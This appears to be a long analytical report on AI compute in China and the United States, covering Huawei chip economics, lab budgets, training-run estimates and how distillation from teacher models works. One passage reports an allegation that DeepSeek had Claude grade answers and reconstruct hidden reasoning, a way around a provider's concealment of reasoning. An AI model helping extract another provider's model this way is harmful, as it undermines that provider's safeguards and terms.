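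If all of Horinger trained one model for 90 days, with its chips running 60 percent of the time at 30 percent utilization, it would perform about 1.1 × 10^26 FLOP. That is 11 times LongCat-2.0's pretraining compute and more than a fifth of the largest run on Epoch AI's list. In practice the run would be smaller, because the site has two generations of chips in separate buildings and Huawei probably divides it among many users. Keeping the whole site synchronized would also be harder than anything a Chinese company has described doing on domestic hardware.

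Z.ai's reported one-gigawatt data center would have about six times Horinger's power capacity. At Horinger's current ratio of power to compute, a gigawatt would support about 480,000 H100e. Epoch AI expects Horinger's next building, which will use Ascend 950s, to need more power per unit of compute. At that ratio, a gigawatt would support only about 270,000 H100e, and filling Z.ai's site would take roughly 550,000 950DT chips. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make about 320,000 950DTs in 2026, so Z.ai would probably have more trouble getting the chips than the electricity.

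### The extra cost, and the practical limit

Replacing one GB300 in training takes eight to ten of Huawei's 950DTs. At the $37,000 per chip that Huawei was quoting in September 2026, those would cost roughly $300,000 to $370,000, seven to nine times as much as one of Nvidia's B300s at about $40,000. At the $20,000 per chip that Epoch AI had assumed before memory became so expensive, they would cost four or five times as much.

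Electricity use rises less than the number of chips. Tech Buzz China and Cunningham estimate that a 950DT uses about as much energy per generated token as a GB300 but produces about a third as many tokens, so it must draw about a third as much power. If the power ratio is the same in training, the eight to ten 950DTs needed to replace a GB300 would use around three times as much electricity. China can probably supply the extra electricity more easily than the extra chips.

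These costs don't rule out a somewhat larger model than LongCat-2.0. Tech Buzz China and Cunningham estimate that 50,000 950DTs could complete a run of 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP, their estimate of the training compute for Moonshot's Kimi K3, in about 49 days. The range is 33 to 146 days, depending on utilization and failures. The 49-day figure assumes 16-bit arithmetic at 30 percent utilization, with the run active 75 percent of the time. Reliable FP8 training could shorten the run, which is one reason the 950 series may improve pretraining more than its H100e rating suggests.

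The final run may use a fifth or less of the compute needed to develop such a model. Tech Buzz China and Cunningham therefore suggest a program on the scale of K3 would need 50,000 to 100,000 chips for much of a year. A lab could use chips from smaller Chinese designers for experiments, data generation and serving customers, and keep its Ascends together for the main run. That would be expensive but feasible for a company with priority access to Huawei's supply.

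Matching the largest American runs would take far more chips. A run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP would need about 560,000 950DTs for 90 days, even if utilization stayed as high as on a cluster of 50,000. That is more than Huawei's estimated output of the chip for all of 2026, and more than ten times as many chips as Meituan used.

DeepSeek and Moonshot still appear to reserve Nvidia chips for their most important runs, according to Tech Buzz China and Cunningham. Alibaba may be switching to Chinese chips sooner. 第一财经 reported in a November headline that Alibaba's Qwen team was already training its next generation of models on chips from T-Head, the company's own chip designer. If that includes pretraining the flagship, it will be a better test of Chinese hardware than LongCat-2.0, because Alibaba has been able to train on Nvidia chips abroad and would be choosing domestic ones for a model that has to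 compete.

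## What the labs spend and how large their training runs are

China's AI startups spend one or two hundred million dollars a year on compute to develop their models, while the leading American labs spend billions. The gap in the size of their final training runs is somewhat smaller, because a lab short of chips can cut experiments more easily than the run that produces its next model.

### Budgets

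In 2025 Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute as MiniMax and Z.ai (also called Zhipu) combined, and OpenAI spent even more, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). The Anthropic figure is approximate because Epoch AI based it on press reports of an "optimistic" company projection of $4.5 billion in revenue and a $5.2 billion loss before depreciation and similar items. Those numbers imply costs of about $9.7 billion, only part of which was compute. The Chinese figures are firmer because MiniMax and Z.ai disclosed their R&D compute spending when they went public in Hong Kong in January 2026.

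Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much compute each of the five largest American labs uses, based on their power capacity, financial filings and analysts' estimates.

| Lab | Compute used, December 2025 (million H100e) | 90% range (million H100e) |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 | 1.25 to 2.19 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 | 1.01 to 2.55 |
| Anthropic | 1.19 | 0.84 to 1.72 |
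| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 | 0.61 to 1.64 |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 | 0.55 to 0.70 |

The five labs together had about 6.1 million H100e, more than twice ChinaTalk's estimate for all Chinese users combined. OpenAI alone had almost as much compute as ChinaTalk counted inside China. OpenAI's compute grew 17-fold in two years, and the company has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget.

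The startups' budgets can be converted into chips too. MiniMax spent $141 million on R&D compute in the year to September 2025, and Z.ai spent $216 million in the year to June 2025. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, assume that renting an Nvidia H800 costs $1.50 to $3.00 an hour. At $2.25, MiniMax's budget would pay for about 7,000 chips running all year and Z.ai's for about 11,000. OpenAI's R&D compute budget for 2024, about $5 billion, would have paid for 250,000. (Z.ai had somewhat more than this suggests, because its figure leaves out hardware it owns.)

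Chinese labs also have much less revenue to spend on compute. China's six leading AI firms together earn about 10 percent as much AI revenue as OpenAI and Anthropic combined, according to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*. The two American companies' annualized revenue rose from $30 billion at the start of 2026 to $105 billion in August, according to Epoch AI's *An update on AI's most important number* (2026). If the 10 percent applies to the August figure, the six Chinese firms earn around $10 billion a year, less than OpenAI plans to spend on compute every three months.

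Alibaba and ByteDance are much richer than the startups. Chan (2026) told a House of Representatives committee that Alibaba plans to invest more than $53 billion in AI over three years (*Testimony of Kyle I. Chan, Ph.D*). That is about $18 billion a year, or 50 times the R&D compute spending of MiniMax and Z.ai combined, though much of it will go to data centers for Alibaba's cloud customers. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned to spend a combined $650 billion in 2026, an average per company of nine times Alibaba's annual figure.

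ByteDance is a private company, so its spending is harder to determine. But one of its training runs used 12,288 chips, more than Z.ai could rent with its entire R&D budget. ByteDance also operates large clusters for TikTok.

Money also buys less compute in China, because Huawei's chips do much less arithmetic per dollar than Nvidia's. Huxiu's *KIMI之殇* (2026), an article about Moonshot's shortage of compute, reports that DeepSeek plans to deploy at least 160,000 of Huawei's 950-series chips, ten times the allocation its founder reportedly described in July. At the $37,000 Huawei was quoting for a 950DT in September, that many chips would cost almost $6 billion. DeepSeek would need far more money than MiniMax or Z.ai has been spending, and Huawei would have to be able to produce enough chips.

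The compute gap between American and Chinese labs therefore depends heavily on which Chinese company is compared. Parrack estimates that a leading American lab has 3.5 times as much compute as its Chinese counterpart. If the American lab is OpenAI, the Chinese lab would have about 500,000 H100e, which only a company like ByteDance or Alibaba could plausibly have. OpenAI has roughly 20 to 40 times as much compute as MiniMax or Z.ai.

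### Experiments before the final run

Most R&D compute goes to work other than the final training runs of released models. Denain and Wu estimated how much three companies spent on those runs.

| Company | R&D compute | Share spent on final runs | Final runs | Everything else |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | $5 billion | 9.6% | $480 million | $4.5 billion |
| MiniMax | $141 million | 22.6% | $32 million | $109 million |
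| Z.ai | $216 million | 12.3% | $27 million | $189 million |

OpenAI spent 15 times as much as MiniMax on final runs and 41 times as much on everything else. It spent 18 times as much as Z.ai on final runs and 24 times as much on everything else. This fits the idea that labs with small budgets cut experiments first. A lab can test half as many ideas and still release a model, but if its final run is too small, few people will want the model.

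The estimates are rough, though. To get the cost of a final run, Denain and Wu divided the FLOP used to train each model by the chips' effective speed, then multiplied the resulting hours by the rental price. They assumed pretraining utilization was between 15 and 35 percent. Together with the range of rental prices, this makes the highest cost estimate almost five times the lowest.

MiniMax's high share also depends on a video generator, Hailuo 02, whose training could have cost anything from $5 million to $51 million. Without the Hailuo models, final runs would account for about 12 percent of MiniMax's spending on R&D compute, similar to the shares at the other two companies. This is a lower bound, since the total still includes experiments for the video models. Experiments also leave chips idle more often than final runs do, so they make up a smaller share of the computation than of the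 spending.

Companies behind the frontier should need fewer experiments than the leaders because they can see which ideas worked. Denain and Wu point out that such a company could reproduce a frontier result for a fraction of the original cost. If so, these companies should put a larger share of their R&D compute into final runs. MiniMax may fit this prediction but Z.ai doesn't, and three companies are too few to settle the question. Even MiniMax spends several times as much on other R&D as on final runs, which suggests that learning from others hasn't removed the need to experiment.

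A shortage of compute can also push a lab toward better methods. Epoch AI suggests that labs with small training runs can try risky designs more easily than labs with enormous runs, which may prefer familiar ones. DeepSeek had relatively little compute when it developed an attention mechanism that needs much less memory and a reinforcement learning method that needs less compute.

The benefits of some ideas appear only in large tests, and other ideas save more compute as models grow. The Transformer (the design behind nearly all language models), scaling laws and reasoning models all came from Google or OpenAI. Those companies can also pay researchers more. Junior research scientists at OpenAI and Anthropic earn around $350,000 a year, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek.

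Chinese labs partly make up for this by publishing their results. Moonshot's Kimi K3 uses an attention mechanism and an expert-routing method that DeepSeek developed, according to *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report*, so Moonshot could build on experiments DeepSeek had already paid for. American labs can read the same papers, so publishing helps Chinese labs pool their research more than it helps them close the gap with the United States.

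### What Chinese lab leaders say about compute

Leaders of several Chinese labs have said that a lack of compute holds them back. At a conference in Beijing in January 2026, Lin Junyang, then technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen team, said that American labs had 10 to 100 times as much compute as Chinese ones, according to eWeek's *Chinese Tech Leaders Temper Expectations in Global AI Race* (2026). That estimate fits the startups' budgets well but looks high for Alibaba.

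It is more plausible for research compute alone. Lin said Chinese labs were "stretched to the limit just from meeting daily demand," which took up the vast majority of their compute. OpenAI divided its compute about evenly between R&D and serving users in 2025. If a Chinese lab had a tenth of OpenAI's compute and used 80 percent of it to serve customers, OpenAI would have 25 times as much compute for research.

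Chinese AI services processed about 500 trillion tokens a day in June 2026, almost four times as many as in December, according to Huxiu. Moonshot didn't have enough compute after releasing K3, so it paused new subscriptions. Subscribers complained of tighter usage limits when it released an updated model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, in October. One developer's test suggested that the old subscription had provided almost twice as much use, measured at Moonshot's prices, but that result may not represent all users.

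Tang Jie, Z.ai's co-founder and chief AI scientist, told the January conference that the gap between the two countries might be widening, because American companies have strong models they haven't released. Yao Shunyu, Tencent's chief AI scientist, was more hopeful and thought the world's leading AI company could be Chinese within three to five years. But Yao didn't dispute the chip shortage, and said Chinese researchers were good at getting the most out of few chips. Speakers put the chance of a Chinese company overtaking the American leaders in that time at under 20 percent.

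Chi and Xu report the most recent statement, from December 6, 2026, in which MiniMax founder Yan Junjie gave the company's new M4 model 50 points out of 100 and said limited compute had been the biggest constraint in building it. MiniMax had redesigned the model to work with only about 0.2 percent of the data at a time and used solid-state drives in the computation. Yan claimed this made M4 55 times as efficient as it had been two months earlier. That figure can't be converted into pretraining savings, because Yan gave only an overall number and these techniques are especially useful for running models on long texts.

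These leaders have reasons to emphasize the shortage, since it helps explain a disappointing product and supports requests for money or chips. But customers and investors hear the same statements, and admitting that a new flagship deserves half marks could put them off. The statements also agree with the financial disclosures, so the shortage is very probably real, even if Lin's multiple is only a rough guess.

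### Estimated training runs

Moonshot's K3 shows how uncertain an estimate can be even when a company publishes a detailed report. K3 has 104 billion active parameters, as Yicai's *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model* confirms. But Moonshot hasn't disclosed the number of training tokens or chips, according to Wallstreetcn's *一文读懂Kimi K3 预训练*. If it used 35 trillion tokens, about as many as DeepSeek V4 and LongCat-2.0, then

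C = 6 × (1.04 × 10^11) × (3.5 × 10^13) = 2.2 × 10^25 FLOP

The total would be 1.2 × 10^25 with 20 trillion tokens and 3.1 × 10^25 with 50 trillion. Before Moonshot published its report, *Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works* estimated 50 billion active parameters, which would have halved all three figures.

Moonshot's hardware provides a rough check on the token count. Wallstreetcn estimates that Moonshot, like DeepSeek, has several thousand chips of the H100's generation but probably no large clusters of newer ones. At 40 percent utilization and 90 percent running time, 8,000 H100s would take 88 days to perform 2.2 × 10^25 FLOP. That is a normal length for a large run, so 35 trillion tokens is a reasonable assumption. Fifty trillion would take about four months and can't be ruled out.

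| Model | Release | Estimated training FLOP | Basis and uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2 | July 2025 | 3.0 × 10^24 | Published parameters and tokens, pretraining only |
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | 4 × 10^24 | Epoch AI's estimate |
| DeepSeek V4 (larger model) | April 2026 | 9.7 × 10^24 | Published parameters and tokens, pretraining only |
| LongCat-2.0 | June 2026 | 1.0 × 10^25 | Published parameters, at least 35 trillion tokens |
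| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 2.2 × 10^25 | 1.2 to 3.1 × 10^25 for 20 to 50 trillion tokens |
| OpenAI o1 | 2024 | 4 × 10^25 | Epoch AI's guess, assuming GPT-4o as the base model |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 5 × 10^26 | Epoch AI's estimate, the largest known run |

The K2 figure uses the 32 billion active parameters and 15.5 trillion tokens given in *Kimi K2* (2025), Moonshot's technical report.

Grok 4 used about 23 times as much compute as K3, but the gap in pretraining is probably smaller. According to a comment on *tdko's Shortform*, xAI acknowledged that reinforcement learning took up about half of Grok 4's compute. If Epoch AI's total includes both pretraining and reinforcement learning, Grok 4's pretraining took around 2.5 × 10^26 FLOP, or 11 times K3's.

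Grok 4 is a year older than K3, though, and American developers have published no comparable figures for their newest models, such as GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2. OpenAI's total compute gives a rough idea of how large their training runs could be. It averaged about 900,000 H100e in 2025. If half went to R&D and a tenth of that to final runs, the final runs had the equivalent of 45,000 H100s all year. At the same utilization and running time as before, those chips would perform about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, the same as was used to train Grok 4.

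Tripling the budget in 2026 would allow at least 1.5 × 10^27 FLOP for all of OpenAI's final runs that year, if the shares stayed the same. The largest run would use only part of that total, but a single run of 10^27 FLOP is plausible and would be about 45 times the size of K3's.

The newest Chinese models may not have required much larger training runs than K3. K3.1 Pro is also in the 3-trillion-parameter class and came out three months after K3, so Moonshot probably built it by training K3 further. Alibaba previewed Qwen3.8-Max in July. It has 2.4 trillion parameters, but Wallstreetcn doesn't report the number of active parameters or training tokens, which are needed to estimate the size of the run.

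### Growth in the two countries

Epoch AI estimates that frontier training compute has grown fivefold a year, with a range of four- to sixfold. Training costs have risen more slowly, by a factor of about 3.5 a year, according to Epoch AI (2026), because chips have become more cost-effective.

The best published comparison of training compute in China and elsewhere uses data only up to January 2025. Epoch AI fitted trend lines to the language models among the ten largest models in China and the ten largest elsewhere at each date. Training compute had grown 2.9-fold a year in China since late 2021 and 4.8-fold a year elsewhere. At its own growth rate, China would have taken about two years to reach the level other countries had reached by January 2025. A different way of fitting the line gave growth of 3.5-fold a year in China and a delay of a year and a half.

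Compute growth in newer models roughly matches the older Chinese trend. From DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025 to K3 in July 2026, estimated training compute rose 5.5-fold, or about 3.1-fold a year. This estimate is based on two models, and R1 may not have been the largest Chinese run of its time. Growth also varied widely by company, with Moonshot's compute rising about sevenfold in the year between K2 and K3, while DeepSeek's only doubled per year between R1 and V4.

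If American training runs grow fivefold a year and Chinese ones threefold, the gap between them doubles about every 16 months. Epoch AI described a slower change in its newsletter in April 2026, judging that the gap in training compute had grown, but not dramatically. Part of the difference between these accounts may come from which models are counted. Some of the largest runs on both sides, including Grok 4, were probably inefficient for their size, so the largest models aren't always the best.

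### Why equal FLOP does not mean equal models

A better design can get more from the same number of FLOP. Moonshot claims that K3 gets about 2.5 times as much from its compute as K2 did, through changes to attention, expert routing and the training system. By that estimate, matching K3's run with K2's design would take about 5.5 × 10^25 FLOP. American labs have surely improved their designs too, though they publish less about them, so applying the 2.5-fold gain only to K3 would overstate the Chinese position.

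Better data may have done more than better model designs to make pretraining more efficient. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, paired public model designs from 2019 to 2025 with public datasets from the same years. They used these combinations to train small models and compared the models' scores on ten fairly easy benchmarks. They found that better data had made training 12 times as efficient, and better designs 3.7 times. Together, these give a 44-fold gain, or almost a doubling every year.

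Their largest runs used 10^19 FLOP, about two million times less than K3, so the exact factors may not hold for frontier models. But a lab with unusually good data could get a much better model than its FLOP count implies, and outsiders seldom see a leading lab's training data.

The 6ND figures in the table also leave out reinforcement learning, which Moonshot used heavily for K3. The company trained nine specialist models as teachers and created 51.2 million isolated test environments during training and evaluation.

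Even a full FLOP count would understate the cost of reinforcement learning, because utilization is lower while models generate text. Denain and Wu put utilization during generation at 5 to 20 percent in their main text and 1 to 10 percent in their appendix, compared with 15 to 35 percent for pretraining. A lab could therefore spend as much on reinforcement learning as on pretraining while performing only a fraction as many FLOP.

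### OpenAI's record of pretraining loss

Pretraining loss directly measures the result of a pretraining run, whatever mix of compute, data and design produced it. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) released OpenAI's internal loss measurements on November 22 and proposed that labs use pretraining loss to set shared safety standards. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, acknowledged that publishing the measurements would show competitors where the company stood.

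The figures are log-perplexity, another name for the average loss. The calculation, as Raschka (2026) explains in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, uses a text the model hasn't seen. It averages the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next. OpenAI used part of its own codebase as the text.

*OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026) reports losses of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4, and 0.76 for a model that began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. The typical probability (geometric mean) that these models gave to the correct next token was therefore about 37, 40, and 47 percent. Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities at a loss between 0.68 and 0.70, or a probability of about 50 percent.

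The improvement was very uneven. Cotra and Denain, of the AI evaluation organization METR, fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's data and calculated a sevenfold acceleration, with loss falling by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterward. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT-5.2 scored about the same as GPT-4, which was almost three years older. Apart from the larger GPT-4.5, OpenAI's progress in that period came mostly from post-training.

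Some of the unevenness may come from the measurement. After GPT-4, OpenAI changed how it splits text into tokens. If the new tokens are longer, each is harder to predict, so the loss goes up even if the model is just as good. That could have hidden some progress between GPT-4 and its successors, but it wouldn't explain the steep fall in 2026 unless OpenAI changed its tokens again. The test set is also small, and the philosopher Toby Ord has suggested that the shape of the curve is an artifact. Anthropic's loss curve, which Kaplan published on December 4, also falls over time. This makes it less likely that OpenAI's overall progress is an illusion, but it doesn't confirm the sudden acceleration.

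OpenAI plotted loss against time. Raschka would have liked to see it plotted against training FLOP, which would help show how much of the improvement came from larger runs. Under the 2020 scaling law, reducing the loss from 0.91 to 0.76 without changing the method would take very roughly 37 times as much compute. Better methods probably account for part of the improvement, as gw suggests.

For Chinese labs, when OpenAI's base models improved may matter more than why. When DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, those models had improved little since GPT-4. R1 could come close to o1 on some benchmarks with perhaps a tenth of the compute, partly because the main advance to copy was in post-training. OpenAI's base models have improved quickly since February 2026, and a lab that can't afford much larger pretraining runs will find it harder to match these gains.

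A weaker base model would slow a lab down without stopping it. Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* compares reasoning models whose parameters anyone can download, which include most leading Chinese models. Among those with equally good base models, scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, still rose about half as fast as the best open models' scores (range 35 to 75 percent). If the same rate applies to a Chinese lab whose base models stopped improving, better post-training would still give it about half its usual progress. Ivanov cautions that the result may not carry over to closed models, and it may not hold for long if labs have to rely on post-training alone.

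## How distillation works and what it costs

Few ways of improving a base model take less compute than distillation. Fine-tuning a student on 100 billion tokens of a teacher's text takes about 0.3 percent of the compute used to pretrain LongCat-2.0, although the lab has to pretrain the student first. The student's gains depend partly on what its developers can get from the teacher. A lab that runs the teacher on its own chips can read the probability the teacher assigns to every possible next token. Other labs have to use an API, the paid connection through which outside programs send prompts to a model, and they usually get only text.

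### Matching the teacher's probabilities

Ordinary pretraining scores only the probability of the token that actually came next, whereas the original form of distillation compares student and teacher across the whole vocabulary:

loss = −Σ p_T(v) × log p_S(v)

The sum runs over every token v, and p_T(v) and p_S(v) are the probabilities that the teacher and the student assign to v. The loss is lowest when the student's probabilities match the teacher's.

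Suppose a training text reads "The cat sat on the mat." Ordinary pretraining uses only the fact that "mat" came last. A teacher model might give "mat" a probability of 40 percent, "floor" 25 percent, "sofa" 10 percent and "of" almost nothing. A student trained on these probabilities learns about many possible endings from one example.

This method needs the teacher's probabilities, which many closed models' APIs do not expose, as *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (2026) points out. It is also awkward when the two models split text differently, because their probabilities then refer to different tokens.

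### Training on generated text

A lab that gets only text can have the teacher answer a large set of prompts, then fine-tune the student on the answers. For a prompt x and an answer made up of the tokens y₁, y₂ and so on, the loss is

loss = −Σ log p_S(y_t | x, y₁ … y_(t−1))

Training a student on text the teacher wrote uses the ordinary pretraining loss. If the lab keeps every answer, the average loss over many samples approaches the full-distribution loss, because the teacher produces each token as often as its probabilities imply. But each sample shows the student only one token at each position, so the student needs more data to learn the same thing.

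The lab can also discard wrong answers, which makes the training data better than the teacher's average output. Such filtering is hard to do with probabilities alone.

A weakness of both methods is that the student trains on text the teacher wrote. In use, the student has to continue text it wrote itself, including any mistakes, and it may have seen few examples of how to recover from them.

### Scoring the student's own answers

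On-policy distillation addresses this by having the student write the answers. The teacher then reads each answer and gives its own probabilities at every token. A common loss is the reverse KL divergence, a measure of the difference between two distributions:

loss = Σ p_S(v) × log [p_S(v) / p_T(v)]

The loss is large where the student assigns a high probability to a token and the teacher assigns it a low one, so training lowers the student's probability for such tokens. DeepSeek and Moonshot used this method to merge the specialist models behind V4 and K3.

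This too requires the teacher's probabilities, so *SODA* (2026) describes the standard version as unusable through an API that returns only text. According to *Rethinking Black-Box On-Policy Distillation* (2026), a substitute has to extract guidance from the teacher's text and apply it to answers the current student has written.

In *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, Ye, Dong and colleagues (2025) at Microsoft built such a substitute. They needed only one answer from the teacher, GPT-5-Chat, to each of 200,000 prompts. They trained a second model, the discriminator, to score the teacher's answers above the student's. They then trained the student with reinforcement learning to raise its scores, and kept training the discriminator so that the student could not exploit any one flaw in it for long.

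### Graders and task writers

A teacher can also help with reinforcement learning by grading the student's attempts or writing problems and tests for it, without writing answers for it to copy. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), DeepSeek had Claude grade answers against rubrics, and distillers also use models to generate tens of thousands of training tasks. A student trained this way can in principle surpass its teacher, because checking a solution is often easier than finding one.

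Many recent models reason at length before answering, and the provider may hide that reasoning from customers. The student's developers then see only the final answer.

| Method | Through an API that returns only text | If the API also hides the reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Matching probabilities | Not possible | Not possible |
| Fine-tuning on generated text | Possible | Possible, but only on final answers |
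| On-policy distillation | Only with a substitute such as a discriminator | Same, comparing final answers |
| Grading answers | Possible | Possible |
| Writing tasks | Possible | Possible |

Hidden reasoning is therefore mainly an obstacle to fine-tuning. One way around it is to give the teacher a finished answer and ask it to write out the reasoning, which Anthropic alleges DeepSeek did with Claude. This reasoning may differ from the reasoning that produced the answer, but it can still be useful training text if the steps are correct. Another way is to use the teacher's final answers to grade the student during reinforcement learning, where the student learns to produce its own reasoning.

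### Style without knowledge

Early attempts to copy ChatGPT made fine-tuning on generated text look much better than it was. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023), Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues fine-tuned open models with 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on up to 150 million tokens, mostly from ChatGPT conversations that users had posted online. Crowd workers rated about 70 percent of the best fine-tuned model's answers as equal to or better than ChatGPT's.

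Tests of factual knowledge gave a very different result. The table has the scores on Natural Questions, a set of short factual questions.

| Training data | 7-billion-parameter model | 13-billion-parameter model |
|---|---|---|
| No ChatGPT data | 17 | 20 |
| Broad ChatGPT conversations | 10 | 15 |
| 6,000 ChatGPT questions and answers in the test's style | 22 | 27 |
| ChatGPT itself | 31 | 31 |

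The students had learned ChatGPT's style. When ChatGPT answered with a list, the untrained model also did so 13 percent of the time, and the most heavily trained student did so 81 percent of the time. A second answer from ChatGPT used a list 83 percent of the time. The students also sounded as authoritative as ChatGPT, which apparently misled raters who didn't check the facts.

Narrow imitation worked much better than broad imitation and closed almost two-thirds of the larger model's gap to ChatGPT. Using a larger base model helped more than adding ChatGPT data. Gudibande and colleagues concluded that knowledge comes mainly from pretraining, and that a small amount of fine-tuning mostly teaches a model how to present what it already knows.

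Some of this still holds for newer models. Ye and colleagues found that plain fine-tuning on GPT-5-Chat's answers raised a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model's score from 50.0 to 50.6 on prompts like those in the training data, but lowered it from 49.1 to 48.2 on a different set of prompts. Their discriminator method raised the two scores to 52.1 and 50.4, slightly above GPT-5-Chat's scores.

That doesn't mean a 14-billion-parameter model had caught up with GPT-5-Chat. The teacher scored only 51.7 and 49.8, and the student was within two points of it before any distillation, so the test barely distinguished between them. GPT-4o assigned the scores by comparing each answer with its own, and the 2023 study had found that style swayed GPT-4's ratings much as it swayed the crowd workers'.

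### The DeepSeek-R1 students

The strongest early evidence that fine-tuning on text can transfer more than style came from reasoning models. When DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, it also released six smaller models trained on R1's output. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes a training set of 804,745 samples averaging 5,355 tokens each, or 4.3 billion tokens in total. That is almost 30 times as much text as the largest dataset in the 2023 study.

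About 600,000 samples contained worked solutions, mostly in mathematics and programming. An intermediate version of R1 attempted each problem several times. DeepSeek kept only correct solutions and removed those that were hard to read, such as ones that mixed languages. The other 200,000 samples covered writing, factual questions, translation and similar tasks, and some reused data from DeepSeek V3.

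DeepSeek then fine-tuned existing Qwen and Llama models on the whole set two or three times, without any reinforcement learning. Epoch AI wrote in a footnote that this distillation used R1's full probability distributions, but the paper describes only fine-tuning on samples. Because that method needs only samples, another lab could have done the same through any API that displayed R1's reasoning.

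| Model | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen student, 1.5 billion parameters | 28.9 | 83.9 | 33.8 | 16.9 |
| Qwen student, 7 billion | 55.5 | 92.8 | 49.1 | 37.6 |
| Llama student, 8 billion | 50.4 | 89.1 | 49.0 | 39.6 |
| Qwen student, 14 billion | 69.7 | 93.9 | 59.1 | 53.1 |
| Qwen student, 32 billion | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 | 57.2 |
| Llama student, 70 billion | 70.0 | 94.5 | 65.2 | 57.5 |
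| DeepSeek-R1 | 79.8 | 97.3 | 71.5 | 65.9 |
| GPT-4o (May 2024) | 9.3 | 74.6 | 49.9 | 32.9 |

AIME and MATH-500 test competition mathematics, GPQA Diamond tests graduate-level science, and LiveCodeBench tests programming. The 32-billion-parameter student reached 91 percent of R1's score on AIME and 87 percent on both GPQA Diamond and LiveCodeBench. Even the smallest student scored three times as high as GPT-4o on AIME, but it scored far below GPT-4o on GPQA Diamond. Mathematical reasoning evidently fits into a small model more easily than broad knowledge does.

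The base model also mattered. The 70-billion-parameter Llama student was trained on the same samples as the largest Qwen student and is more than twice its size, but it did slightly worse on AIME and better in science.

DeepSeek also tested whether reinforcement learning alone could match distillation. It trained a Qwen base model with 32 billion parameters for more than 10,000 steps on mathematics, programming and science problems. That model scored 47.0 on AIME and 40.2 on LiveCodeBench, while the distilled model scored 72.6 and 57.2.

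Distillation probably also used less compute than reinforcement learning. Each reinforcement learning step involved 512 attempts, and the whole run produced at least 5.1 million. If the attempts averaged 8,000 tokens, a little less than R1 used on contest problems, the run took about 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP. Distilling into the same model by fine-tuning it on 4.3 billion tokens, with two or three passes over the data, took about 2 × 10^21 FLOP, a sixth as much.

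That comparison leaves out the training of the teacher, R1. DeepSeek says R1's reinforcement learning and data creation took 147,000 hours on H800 chips and cost about $294,000. Pretraining V3, R1's base model, took about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, about 1,600 times the compute used to distill the student. Distillation took so little compute because DeepSeek had already trained R1 and Alibaba had already pretrained Qwen.

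### When reinforcement learning is cheaper

Newer experiments show that having a teacher doesn't always save compute. *Unpacking the Compute Efficiency of Strong-to-Weak OPD against GRPO* (Liu, Li et al., 2026) compares on-policy distillation with GRPO, the reinforcement learning method DeepSeek used for R1. GRPO has a model attempt each problem several times and reinforces the attempts that score above the group's average.

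By their count, GRPO takes 10 operations per student parameter for each generated token: two to generate it, two to recompute its probability and six to update the model. Distillation adds two operations per teacher parameter, because the teacher must process every token. With a 4-billion-parameter student and a 32-billion-parameter teacher, distillation takes 2.6 times as much compute per token as GRPO.

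The teacher's extra guidance usually didn't justify the extra compute. On programming problems, GRPO brought the 4-billion-parameter student to 46.4 percent with 0.6 × 10^18 FLOP. Distillation from the 32-billion-parameter teacher peaked at 28.7 percent after more than 100 times as much compute. GRPO also did better on problems that a smaller student had failed in all 32 attempts but its teacher usually solved, where a teacher should have helped most. Distilled students tended to write longer and longer answers, which increased the compute used even further.

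*Distilled Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-training* (2026) reports a better result from using a teacher during reinforcement learning. With a 4-billion-parameter student and an 8-billion-parameter teacher, the student's answers became shorter, so after an early phase each training step took less time than in ordinary reinforcement learning. The teacher had been trained with GRPO, which may have made its answers more concise.

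Liu and colleagues also found that the choice of teacher mattered a great deal. When the teacher was a copy of the student that had already been trained with GRPO, distillation matched its mathematics score with a fiftieth of the compute GRPO had needed. Distilling this way is pointless for one subject, since the lab already has the trained copy, but it is useful for combining several subjects in one model. Training separate specialists in mathematics and programming and then distilling them into one model took 42 percent less compute in total than training one model on both subjects with GRPO.

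These results are compatible with DeepSeek's. The R1 students learned from complete, correct solutions written by a much larger model, while Liu and colleagues had teachers of at most 32 billion parameters score the students' own attempts. A lab can combine the approaches by first fine-tuning on a strong teacher's solutions, then switching to reinforcement learning. DeepSeek expected reinforcement learning to substantially improve its distilled models, but left that work to others.

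### Distillation during pretraining

A lab can also use a teacher throughout pretraining, by replacing the actual next token with the teacher's probabilities as the target. Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Scaling Laws*, tested this at Apple with models of 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters and up to 512 billion training tokens. Their formula for the student's loss has this form:

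L_S = L_T + m × (A / N_S^α + B / D_S^β)^γ

L_T is the teacher's loss, N_S is the student's size and D_S is the number of tokens it trains on. The teacher's own size and training data matter only through L_T. The multiplier m reflects how hard the teacher is for this student to imitate, and it rises as the teacher gets better. At first the improvement in L_T outweighs the rise in m, but eventually a better teacher produces a worse student, an effect researchers call the capacity gap.

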